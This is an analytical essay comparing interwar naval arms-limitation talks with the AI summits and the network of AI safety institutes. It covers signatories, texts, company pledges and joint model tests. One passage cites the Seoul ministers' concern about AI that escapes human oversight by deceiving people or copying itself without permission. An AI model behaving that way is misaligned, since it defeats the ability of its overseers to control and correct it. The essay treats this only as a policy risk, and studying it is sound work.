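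The British had a reasonable case. Germany was already breaking the Versailles limits, and no government was preparing to enforce them. Germany's 1934 naval budget had nearly doubled one-off spending, and the British suspected the money was for submarines and small battleships. A written ceiling at least gave British planners a number to work with. They badly needed one because the Admiralty wanted a fleet equal to the Japanese navy and the strongest European navy combined, which Britain could afford only if the European navies stayed small. Joseph Maiolo argues in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* that the Admiralty also hoped to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet, which Britain knew how to fight.

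France had been less opposed to a larger German navy than it appeared. In July 1934 the British suggested a German fleet of 178,000 tons to the French navy minister, François Piétri. He reserved judgement, but said that if Britain approached Germany he would support it privately even if France objected in public. The final agreement allowed Germany more than twice that tonnage. Britain signed it without France or Italy, two months after all three had condemned German rearmament at Stresa.

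The Anglo-German naval agreement could not have caused Japan's departure, since Japan had given notice six months earlier. It did more damage among the powers that stayed. When Britain tried to bring Germany into the new naval treaty in early 1936, France resisted and wanted an understanding about the Rhineland, the German border region that Versailles had closed to German troops. Hitler sent troops into the region on 7 March, while the naval delegates were still drafting the treaty. In April 1939 he also ended the naval agreement with Britain.

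### The common upper limit and the walkout

The last conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Time's *Naval Conference Dooms Double Barrels* reports that Admiral Nagano Osami, who led the Japanese delegation, refused to discuss anything else until Japan had parity. The main committee spent five of its first ten meetings on his proposal, according to *Japan's Withdrawal* in Papers Past, an online archive of New Zealand newspapers.

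*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, a cable sent in January, contains Davis's statement explaining the refusal. All the powers agreed that each should be equally secure, but Davis argued that equal fleets would not make them so. In his view, a country was secure if it was stronger than an attacker in its own waters, and that also depended on distance, coastlines, bases, land and air forces, and how many overseas territories its navy had to protect.

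To see why this mattered to Britain, suppose it always has to keep two-fifths of its fleet in Europe. Under the 5:3 ratio, it can send three ships to Asia for every three that Japan has. If the fleets are equal, it can send only three for every five. Japan would be clearly superior in Asia, although the treaty described the two navies as equals.

The argument was weaker for the United States, which could send its whole fleet to the Pacific. Japanese critics noted that an American fleet strong enough to defend the Philippines was also strong enough to attack Japan. Davis could reply that the Americans would arrive at the end of a very long supply line. Japan and the United States could not settle the matter between themselves, because the United States insisted on a navy as large as Britain's. Parity with the Americans would therefore also give Japan parity with the British.

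Davis later told a Senate committee that the common upper limit would change 5:5:3 into either 3:3:3 or 5:5:5 (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). At 3:3:3, Britain and the United States would lose 40% of their strength, and at 5:5:5, Japan could grow by two-thirds. The Japanese said they wanted a limit low enough to require cuts from them too, so Britain and the United States would have had to cut even more.

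The Japanese government was divided about when to leave. The Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936) reported from the Tokyo press that the Foreign Ministry wanted to go on arguing Japan's case, while naval spokesmen demanded an early withdrawal. The cabinet instructed Nagano not to withdraw at once if he could avoid it. On 13 January the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, confirmed to Grew that he had prevailed over the navy on this point, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* for 1936. Grew believed that the ministry and the navy disagreed over tactics but wanted the same result.

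By then the Americans and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, wanted an early decision on the common upper limit, and the British refused Japan's request to discuss other subjects first. On 14 January 1936 a Japanese delegate said that Japan wished to leave in the friendliest spirit. The next day the other powers rejected the common upper limit and Japan withdrew. Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws* reports that Japan's spokesman blamed the "adamant opposition" of the others.

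### What the others signed

The remaining powers carried on for ten weeks. Italy, under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia, stayed in the talks but would not sign. On 25 March the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships:

| Type of ship | Usual maximum under the earlier treaties | Maximum under the 1936 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns |
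| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| New cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Submarine | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

The parties to the treaty promised to tell one another their building plans each year and to wait four months after giving the details of a ship before starting it, but they did not limit how many ships a navy could have. Germany and the Soviet Union accepted similar rules in agreements with Britain in 1937.

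The treaty also allowed its limits to be loosened. The 14-inch gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. A broader clause let a party exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship larger than they allowed. Davis told the senators that this flexibility might help the treaty last longer than its predecessors.

The clauses came into use almost at once. Japan refused the 14-inch limit, so the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships, a year after the signing. Early in 1938 the three signatories asked Japan to exchange information about its new ships, and Japan refused that too, according to the contents of the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*. On 30 June 1938 the signatories raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

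Japan had begun to build the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The encyclopedia article *London Naval Treaties* dates the planning of this class to 1934, the year of the preliminary talks. The Japanese navy wanted ships that would outgun any American battleship small enough to pass through the Panama Canal. The 1936 treaty helped its members respond together, but it could not give them information about the ships Japan was building.

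### Did the conference drive Japan out?

According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the historian Stephen Pelz dated the start of the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the failure of this conference. That is a fair date for the end of the limits, but Japan already wanted to leave before the conference met. Its navy removed the officers who might have objected in 1933, and Japan chose to end the Washington treaty in 1934. If the other powers had cancelled the conference of December 1935, the treaties would still have expired a year later.

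The London conference of 1930 deserves more of the blame. It produced a good treaty, but Hamaguchi had to defeat his own naval staff to get it, with the Americans hinting that Japan might otherwise be isolated. The fleet faction used that defeat to recruit supporters and then changed the rules. Katō Kanji's campaign also fits the theory that demands made in public are hard to drop. By late 1934 Grew thought Japan had "burned her bridges behind her" by stirring up public opinion for parity, though he believed its leaders could change that opinion again if they had to. The meetings gave the fleet faction an issue and a deadline, but they did not cause the conquest of Manchuria or the murder of Inukai, which did more to end civilian control.

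Economic beliefs had also changed. In the 1920s most governments thought cutting naval budgets would help their economies. By the mid-1930s many believed that spending, even on warships, brought recovery, and Japan had recovered early. In the repeated game described earlier, a race was worth 1 to each side, and restraint required a weight of at least 0.5 on next year's outcome. If shipyard jobs make a race worth 2, the required weight rises to 2/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If a race is worth as much as restraint, the required weight is 1, and scheduling another conference makes no difference.

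Japan still left in an orderly way. It gave the required notice, and its diplomats tried to keep the last conference going. Institutionalists would expect this of a state that fears losing future cooperation, but that fear affected only how Japan left. The decision to leave fits the realists' prediction that a member leaves once it expects to do better alone.

Japan's notice gave the other powers two years' warning, from the end of 1934, that the limits would expire, but they made poor use of the time. In Britain the Admiralty had been so sure the talks would show Japan to be hostile that in July 1934 it withdrew its building plans for a year, expecting to win the argument later. It also turned down £13 million for bases, oil and repairs to the existing fleet. Maurer and Maurer write that Roosevelt kept to a policy of restraint even after Japan walked out, hoping to draw it back into negotiation.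 Hall describes American building programmes in 1933 and 1934, but these only brought the US Navy up to the treaty limits. In January 1936 the Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement" in Japan's withdrawal.

### What a better meeting could have changed

More senior delegates at the last conference might have settled the cruiser question faster, but they could not have given Hirota authority over the Japanese navy. In 1930 MacDonald had led the British delegation, and Hoover had sent two cabinet members. In 1935 Roosevelt sent Davis and an admiral, and Stanley Baldwin, prime minister again, left the negotiating to others.

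A firmer common front would have been more useful. In September 1934 Lord Lothian, a former British minister, proposed that Britain and the United States threaten to build two ships for every one Japan built. Grew thought Japan's policy was based on the belief that the Americans would never build even to their treaty limits, so a funded joint programme might have strengthened the Japanese who feared a naval race. But Roosevelt was unsympathetic when Lothian raised his ideas in Washington, and the State Department's Japan specialist had warned that joint pressure might give Tokyo an excuse to refuse to negotiate. The threat would also have depended on votes in Congress and Parliament, which no conference could provide.

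The best chance of keeping Japan in was probably to ask it for less. In November 1934 Matsudaira had said that advance notice of new ships was negotiable. On 28 December, the day before Japan gave notice of withdrawal, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, its chief naval negotiator, discussed technical questions with the head of the US Navy. Davis thought Yamamoto was acting on his own initiative and looking for a way to extend the limits on some types of ship. But the Americans had decided to treat Japan's withdrawal notice as the end of the talks, and when the powers met again a year later they spent the first five weeks mostly on parity. A conference that began with the exchange of information might have kept Japan in a weaker agreement for a few more years. The navy would have had to give up the secrecy around the *Yamato*, though, and by 1935 nobody in the Japanese cabinet could have forced it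 to.

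## Have the AI summits brought states' expectations closer?

Japan had to give two years' notice before it could leave the naval treaties, so the other powers knew when its obligations would end. Governments at the AI summits have no such duty and can decline to sign one year and sign the next, as the United States, Britain and China have all done. Evidence of shared expectations must therefore come from the lists of signatories, the wording of the texts, and what governments and companies did afterwards. By most of these measures, the summits made the most progress in the first seven months of the series.

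### Who signed

Published counts of signatories differ. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, published by a research institute in Washington, gives 61 for Paris, but the official list has 60. The New Delhi total kept rising after the summit as more governments joined, including Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The official lists give this picture:

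| Text | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
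| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eighteen countries and the EU have signed a text at every summit. They include Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States, Britain or China. Those three have signed the same text only twice, at Bletchley Park and New Delhi. All three have kept attending, so the series partly shows the first sign of shared expectations.

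The group without China had formed before the Seoul summit. On the second day at Bletchley Park, ten countries and the EU issued a joint statement with leading companies on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the same governments that signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meetings in Seoul, but China did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

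The wording does not fully explain China's absence. China might have declined to sign the Seoul Declaration because the leaders promised in it to protect "democratic values" and supported a code of conduct that came out of the G7, to which China does not belong. But China also stayed out of the ministers' statement, which contains neither point.

### What governments promised

The texts became more specific between Bletchley Park and Seoul, and much less specific after that.

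| Text | Severe risk | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | To identify risks together, develop their own policies and support joint research |
| Seoul Declaration | A general reference to the risks of AI | To support safety institutes and cooperation between them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | To work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit |
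| Paris statement | No mention; a reference to risks to "information integrity" | To support AI in the public interest and study AI's effects on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi declaration | No mention; a reference to "potential security aspects" | To take note of voluntary charters, platforms and guides |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* describes a serious danger but commits governments to little. The signatories agreed that nobody fully understood what the most advanced models could do, which made the risks hard to predict. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Each government would set policy to suit its own circumstances, so it would be hard to show that any had broken the agreement.

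The ministers at Seoul were more specific. Their text, reprinted by the Australian Government, describes two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, seeking chemical or biological weapons. Or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The British hosts presented this as an agreement among all the signatories in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

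The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The wording was cautious, but it set a task and a deadline that outsiders could check. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the missed deadline, and the New Delhi declaration does not return to the subject. Governments seem to have dropped the promise, at least at the summits.

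A threshold would have been hard to define. The ministers thought it might depend on a model's capabilities, its safeguards, its likely uses and the larger system around it. The same model could then be above the threshold in one product and below it in another. The naval negotiators of 1922 solved a simpler version of this problem by leaving fuel out of a ship's weight. The ministers had begun to do something similar by proposing to assess a model's risks as if it had no safeguards.

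By the New Delhi summit, governments had stopped trying to define severe risk. That summit's declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk" or "safety". The Bletchley Declaration never uses the word "voluntary", although it is no more binding. The second sign of shared expectations, that texts grow more specific, is therefore missing after May 2024.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

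A British government spokesperson said the Paris statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security, according to the Law Gazette. DW, the German broadcaster, reported the same objections.

Journalists also asked whether Britain was following the American lead. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson replied that they did not know the American position, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Britain did join the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and supported a statement on cybersecurity. It would probably have avoided the coalition if it had only wanted to please Washington, which disliked the emphasis on the environment.

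The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no formal reasons. CSIS reported that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateral institutions and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States set three conditions. The statement was not to mention existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), AI's effects on the environment, or the United Nations. The English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada leaves out existential risk but mentions the other two, so if The Times was right, the organisers met one of the three conditions.

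Vice President JD Vance explained the American position more fully in his speech, warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. China, the likely target of that remark, signed the statement.

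The Law Gazette called the two governments' reasons for not signing in Paris apparently contrary, since Britain wanted a firmer text and the United States wanted fewer international rules. A shorter text that dealt with the security risks of the most advanced models and left out the environment and inclusion might have satisfied both. Ó hÉigeartaigh recommends separate talks on these risks, partly because he thinks the United States would find them easier to accept. But many of the 58 countries that signed in Paris would have had less reason to sign the shorter text.

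### How Paris 2025 compares with Geneva 1927

Both meetings showed in public that leading powers wanted different things. Useful technical work also continued away from the main dispute: draft rules on destroyers and submarines in 1927, and research on AI risks and the companies' safety plans in 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that organisations had to present much of the 2025 work in hotels around Paris because the official programme had so little room for it.

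The two disputes had different causes. In 1927 Britain and the United States quarrelled over numbers and types of cruisers, and neither had understood the other's plans beforehand. In Paris they had no quarrel with each other, and the reported American conditions suggest that the organisers knew at least some of the objections in advance. Better preparation might have produced a different text, but ignorance of the objections was not the main problem.

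Hoover and MacDonald rescued the naval talks after taking office in 1929, but new leaders had the opposite effect on the AI summits. The two governments that refused to sign in Paris had both come to power after the Seoul summit, Britain's in July 2024 and America's in January 2025. Both gave little weight to their predecessors' promises, though Britain's new government still wanted international work on security risks.

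The two series of meetings differed most in how they recovered. The naval powers took two and a half years to meet again, but in London they set limits on the cruisers they had quarrelled over. The United States and Britain rejoined the AI summits after a year, with a text that left out severe risk. This restored participation but gave no government a better idea of how the others would treat a dangerous model.

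### From safety to action to impact

The theme changed partly because of the hosts. CSIS reports that Britain limited its summit to 100 people from about 30 countries with more advanced AI. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and wanted investment in its AI industry, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in such investment. India organised its summit around seven subjects, including skills, science, energy and wider access to AI.

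Inviting more countries also changed what governments wanted to discuss. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). All other countries share the remaining 10% or so. For most of their governments, getting access to AI is a more pressing problem than controlling models they do not build.

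The consultations for the UN dialogue of July 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, support this explanation. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and public services. Most other groups put safety first. A host that invites a hundred governments is therefore likely to get a text about access, even if scientists and campaigners would prefer something else.

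Politics outside the summits mattered too. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and others underestimated how quickly priorities were changing, especially after the American election. The G7 also lost interest. In May 2026 it updated the reporting system for its own code of conduct, which had been supported at Seoul, but its leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Évian in June. Since the G7 is a small club of rich democracies, the size of the AI summits cannot be the whole explanation. This fits better with the view that meetings reflect politics than with the view that they create divisions.

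### Drift or wider consent

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the summits drifted from their purpose. He argues that the Bletchley Park summit was useful because it focused on extreme risks, which few international bodies dealt with, while others were already working on fairness, development and the many everyday harms of AI. In his view, the Paris summit gave up that focus to promote innovation and investment, and discussion of everyday harms was muted there too. Some campaigners reached a similar view. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement.

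The other reading is that the first summits were too small to represent the world, and that later hosts gained wider consent. The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley Park to 90, including Russia, for New Delhi. The summits also covered wider subjects from the start, with the Bletchley Declaration discussing public services, the digital divide and help for developing countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a summit to 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested one in London on the ethical use of AI.

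Both readings are partly true, but they concern different kinds of agreement. At the New Delhi summit, nearly half the world's governments accepted a common statement about the benefits of AI, but they learned very little about how a rival would handle a dangerous model.

The kind of calculation used earlier for failed conferences shows why. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival would hold back such a model. Suppose also that a rival willing to hold back would sign a demanding text 80% of the time, while an unwilling one would sign it only 20% of the time. After the rival signs, the government should put the chance at

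(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If the rival refuses, the estimate falls to 20%. But if the text requires so little that either kind of rival would sign it 95% of the time, a signature leaves the estimate at 50%. The numbers are illustrative, but a text can gain signatures and lose value as evidence in this way.

The institutionalists' defence of loose first texts depends on later ones becoming more exact. The naval powers added exact limits in 1930, but in doing so they lost France and Italy's agreement to the main rules. The AI summits have added members, while their texts have become less detailed. To support the institutionalists' more hopeful view, governments would have to restore some of that detail without losing the United States or China.

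Britain could do little to prevent the change. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over AI companies, the EU's large market and China's economic weight. It could set the agenda as host, but had much less control once France and India took over. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering whether to call for an end to the summits and work through existing bodies instead. The summits continued, but no rule required the next host to return to the Seoul promises.

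### The companies' promises

The most concrete promises at Seoul came from companies, which pledged in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish safety frameworks and hold back systems whose risks they could not reduce. CSIS found just after the Paris summit that many of the companies had complied, though its wording suggests that some had not. The companies still did better than governments did with their thresholds.

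None of these companies presented its framework on the official stage in Paris. They talked about new products instead. The summit therefore gave governments little chance to question the companies in front of other governments.

A promise to hold back a dangerous system is harder to check than a promise to publish a document, because checking it may require private test results and an honest account of why a company changed its plans. Each company also writes its own framework, so two companies could keep their promises and still accept very different levels of risk. The thresholds planned at Seoul might have given governments a common standard for judging the companies.

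At New Delhi, companies made the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first concerned evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). Such evidence could help governments prepare for changes in jobs and skills. But the subject had moved from the dangers of models to the effects of their use, so the new commitments do little to strengthen those made at Seoul.

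### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has lasted better than most of the governments' promises. It began at Bletchley Park as a "State of the Science" report, according to the UK Parliament. Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher, was to bring together what scientists knew about frontier AI and its risks. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers said they wanted more such reports. Over a hundred people contributed to the first full edition, which came out a week before the Paris summit.

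The International AI Safety Report can give governments a common account of the dangers, which they would need before agreeing on limits. In July 2026, officials and experts at a Brookings discussion saw growing agreement across international forums about which risks mattered. They attributed this partly to the International AI Safety Report and the first report of the UN scientific panel, according to Tanner and colleagues. Both reports found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. The two are not fully independent, however, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

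The United States did not endorse the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. This weakened the report as a statement of what the leading powers accepted, though it did not make the science worse. Even full endorsement would have been only a first step towards shared expectations, because two governments can agree that an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon without either expecting the other to stop a company from releasing the system.

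### What governments did at home

The third sign of shared expectations is that states act on the assumption that others will comply. Recent national policies show little evidence of this. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order rules out compulsory licences. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. The British government promised in 2024 to regulate the development of the most advanced models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not done so.

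None of these policies appears to depend on another country keeping a summit promise. Governments may loosen or delay their rules because they trust others to be careful, but also because they fear losing business to a less careful rival. The EU's representative at the UN dialogue warned of a "race to the bottom", which suggests European officials took the second possibility seriously.

The United States and China do share one expectation, that they will compete hard with each other. In his speech, Vance treated dependence on authoritarian technology as a danger. On the Chinese side, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), published by the China-based World Internet Conference, criticised export controls and "technological blockades" as part of a zero-sum approach. Both governments may plan on this expectation, but the summits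 did not create it.

### The other forums of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three other forums took on parts of international AI policy:

| Forum | Members | Main work | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN member states | Discussion of AI's benefits and risks, informed by a scientific panel | The United Nations |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Cooperation on AI innovation | China |
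| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the EU | Secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths | The United States |

The UN dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. La Télé reported that people came from more than 170 countries. The 40-member scientific panel does not make policy recommendations, because the co-chairs think that would politicise its evidence. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser's speech stressed economic growth and the use of AI. The panel has a three-year remit, but the dialogue is authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

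China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the organization will probably have its headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a way to share innovation. Zeng and colleagues presented the proposal as a Chinese contribution to global governance and wanted the UN at the centre of the wider system. Tanner and colleagues thought China wanted to build an alternative set of institutions.

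The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten new partners joined in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. That month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting rapid growth in AI. The US government also planned a system to trace shipments of chips, AI equipment and important minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

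The UN dialogue looks most like a division of labour. It is open to everyone, and the countries that signed the Paris statement had supported both the dialogue and the scientific panel. In the naval deals of 1928 and 1935, by contrast, a few governments settled matters that concerned others who were not present.

Pax Silica is closer to those deals because it strengthens one group of countries in a contest with China. But it is public, and it did not replace an agreement under negotiation at the AI summits, which have never tried to limit chips. The Anglo-French deal of 1928, by contrast, covered the ships that Britain and the United States had failed to agree on. Pax Silica could become a more direct problem if governments later wanted to use chips to measure AI development, because China would have little reason to trust shipping records from a system led by its rival.

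The World AI Cooperation Organization could teach skills and share technology while other forums deal with severe risk, or it could write standards that compete with American ones. Its founding agreement and planned permanent headquarters give it a practical advantage over the AI summits.

Governments do not seem to have divided into closed camps. Of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June 2026, seven had endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China. Many states are joining whatever seems useful. This reduces the risk of a complete split, but officials may hear similar speeches in several forums without having to settle a disagreement in any of them.

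### What Switzerland plans for Geneva 2027

The Swiss government has chosen two priorities for Geneva 2027: prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Safety is therefore an official aim again, but the word "use" leaves unclear how far the summit will address dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.

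Fabiola Gianotti, who led the CERN particle physics laboratory near Geneva from 2016 to 2025, is organising the summit as the government's delegate. She has experience running a scientific institution with many member states, including some that disagree about much else. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results.

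Switzerland does not plan to push for extensive rules at the 2027 summit in Geneva. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the preparations, supports international governance if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). He also wants developing countries to take part and wants closer links between rules, science and practical uses. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss president presented Geneva as a natural place for countries to cooperate on new technology.

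Preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit are unusually open. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes a series of public events called Road to Geneva, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can discuss the agenda. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) describes an earlier consultation held by two Swiss groups. The groups found broad agreement on what kind of summit it should be, but the participants were not a representative sample.

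Open consultation will help the hosts learn what many people want, but it is a poor substitute for private talks between governments that disagree. Governments did much of their negotiating in such talks before the London conference of 1930. The Seoul ministers named two dangerous capabilities but never agreed when a government should act on them, and that question would suit private talks. If the United States, Britain and China had all seen a proposal on even one of these capabilities before June 2027, that would be a larger step than another increase in signatories.

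## Does the network of AI safety institutes give states a common measure?

Even if governments agreed on when a model becomes too dangerous, testers in different countries would still have to reach the same answer about whether a particular model had crossed that threshold. The naval powers had a similar problem with warships and solved only part of it.

### Standard tons and legend tons

The 1922 treaty measured fleets by standard displacement, which left out the weight of fuel. That suited a navy with few overseas bases, because the fuel its ships carried for long voyages did not count against its tonnage limit.

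The standard ton worked as a common measure only if every navy used it. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, reports that the British caused surprise at Geneva in 1927 by revealing that they had counted their capital ships in "legend" tons, a different unit. In standard tons their fleet came to about 604,000, which put the ratio of the three largest navies closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3. The different unit explains only part of that gap, because the treaty had let Britain start with about 80,000 tons more than the United States.

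Reweighing the ships could correct a mistake like that, but it could not settle the dispute over cruisers. Two officers might agree on the weights of a new cruiser with 8-inch guns and an older, smaller one with 6-inch guns, and still disagree about how many of the smaller ships equalled one of the larger.

### The yardstick of 1929

The US government had wanted a "yardstick" for navies since 1921, when Charles Evans Hughes asked the General Board for one. In February 1929 Admiral Jones, who had resisted concessions at Geneva, suggested a formula for comparing the value of a cruiser carrying 6-inch guns with that of a 10,000-ton cruiser carrying 8-inch guns. He hoped that the American building programme and Britain's existing cruisers could then both fit within 300,000 tons. In April Hugh Gibson put the idea to the League of Nations disarmament commission. Each cruiser would count as a number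 of "equivalent" tons, adjusted for its age and guns.

President Hoover asked Jones for figures. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because its crew could load it by hand and fire it faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of a twenty-year life, while the General Board put the figure at 50%.

A made-up example shows how the formula would have worked. Suppose a cruiser loses value evenly with age, although Jones thought the loss was faster towards the end. A ten-year-old ship of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns would then count as

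7,500 × 0.80 × 0.96 = 5,760 tons

A new 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns would count as 10,000 tons. The table shows how a fleet of thirty of the smaller ships would count under other assumptions. The gun value of 0.80 is invented.

| Value kept after ten years | Value of a 6-inch gun | One ship | Thirty ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Jones) | 0.96 | 5,760 tons | 172,800 tons |
| 75% (General Board) | 0.96 | 5,400 tons | 162,000 tons |
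| 80% (Jones) | 0.80 | 4,800 tons | 144,000 tons |

Changing the gun value alone changes the total by 28,800 tons, or nearly three large cruisers, and by September 1929 Britain and the United States were only three large cruisers apart. Britain had reason to want a low value for the 6-inch gun, because its small ships would then use up less of its allowance, and the Americans had reason to want a high one. With the formula, they would have argued over its values instead of the number of ships.

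The yardstick was also hard to explain. Ambassador Dawes wanted a final text that ordinary people could understand, according to the Thames Star's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* (1929). The yardstick was meant to settle an argument, but in January 1930 a newspaper article, *The American Fleet*, used it to argue that the US Navy was far superior in destroyers, submarines and aircraft.

The yardstick was still useful. Braisted credits it with bringing the two governments back to negotiation, although TIME reported that the British at first put it aside until after their general election. The treaty of 1930 avoided the problem by dividing cruisers into two types by gun size and giving each type its own tonnage limit. The General Board had always considered tonnage by type the most dependable measure.

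### Ten members, without China

The Network is the closest governments have come to a joint effort to measure AI. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. All of the members except Kenya had signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024.

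The founding documents put safety first. The members wanted "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. They also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including reproducibility.

The Network has met more often than the summits have been held. Its members presented a joint test, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), in Paris the week the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement. They met in Vancouver that July and in San Diego in December, and planned another meeting for the New Delhi summit. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced that in San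 Diego the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice.

### What the joint tests found

The Network has run three joint exercises. The United States took part only in the first, and the other nine members all took part in the two held in 2025.

| Exercise | Who ran or led it | Models | Material |
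|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public tests, one of them in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Four unnamed models, two in each half of the exercise | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

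In the 2024 exercise, testers in three countries gave the same school mathematics problems to Llama, a model Meta lets anyone download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The testers compared code and found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and cut off its working at different lengths. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. This was a difference in counting that partners could fix, like the legend tons of 1927.

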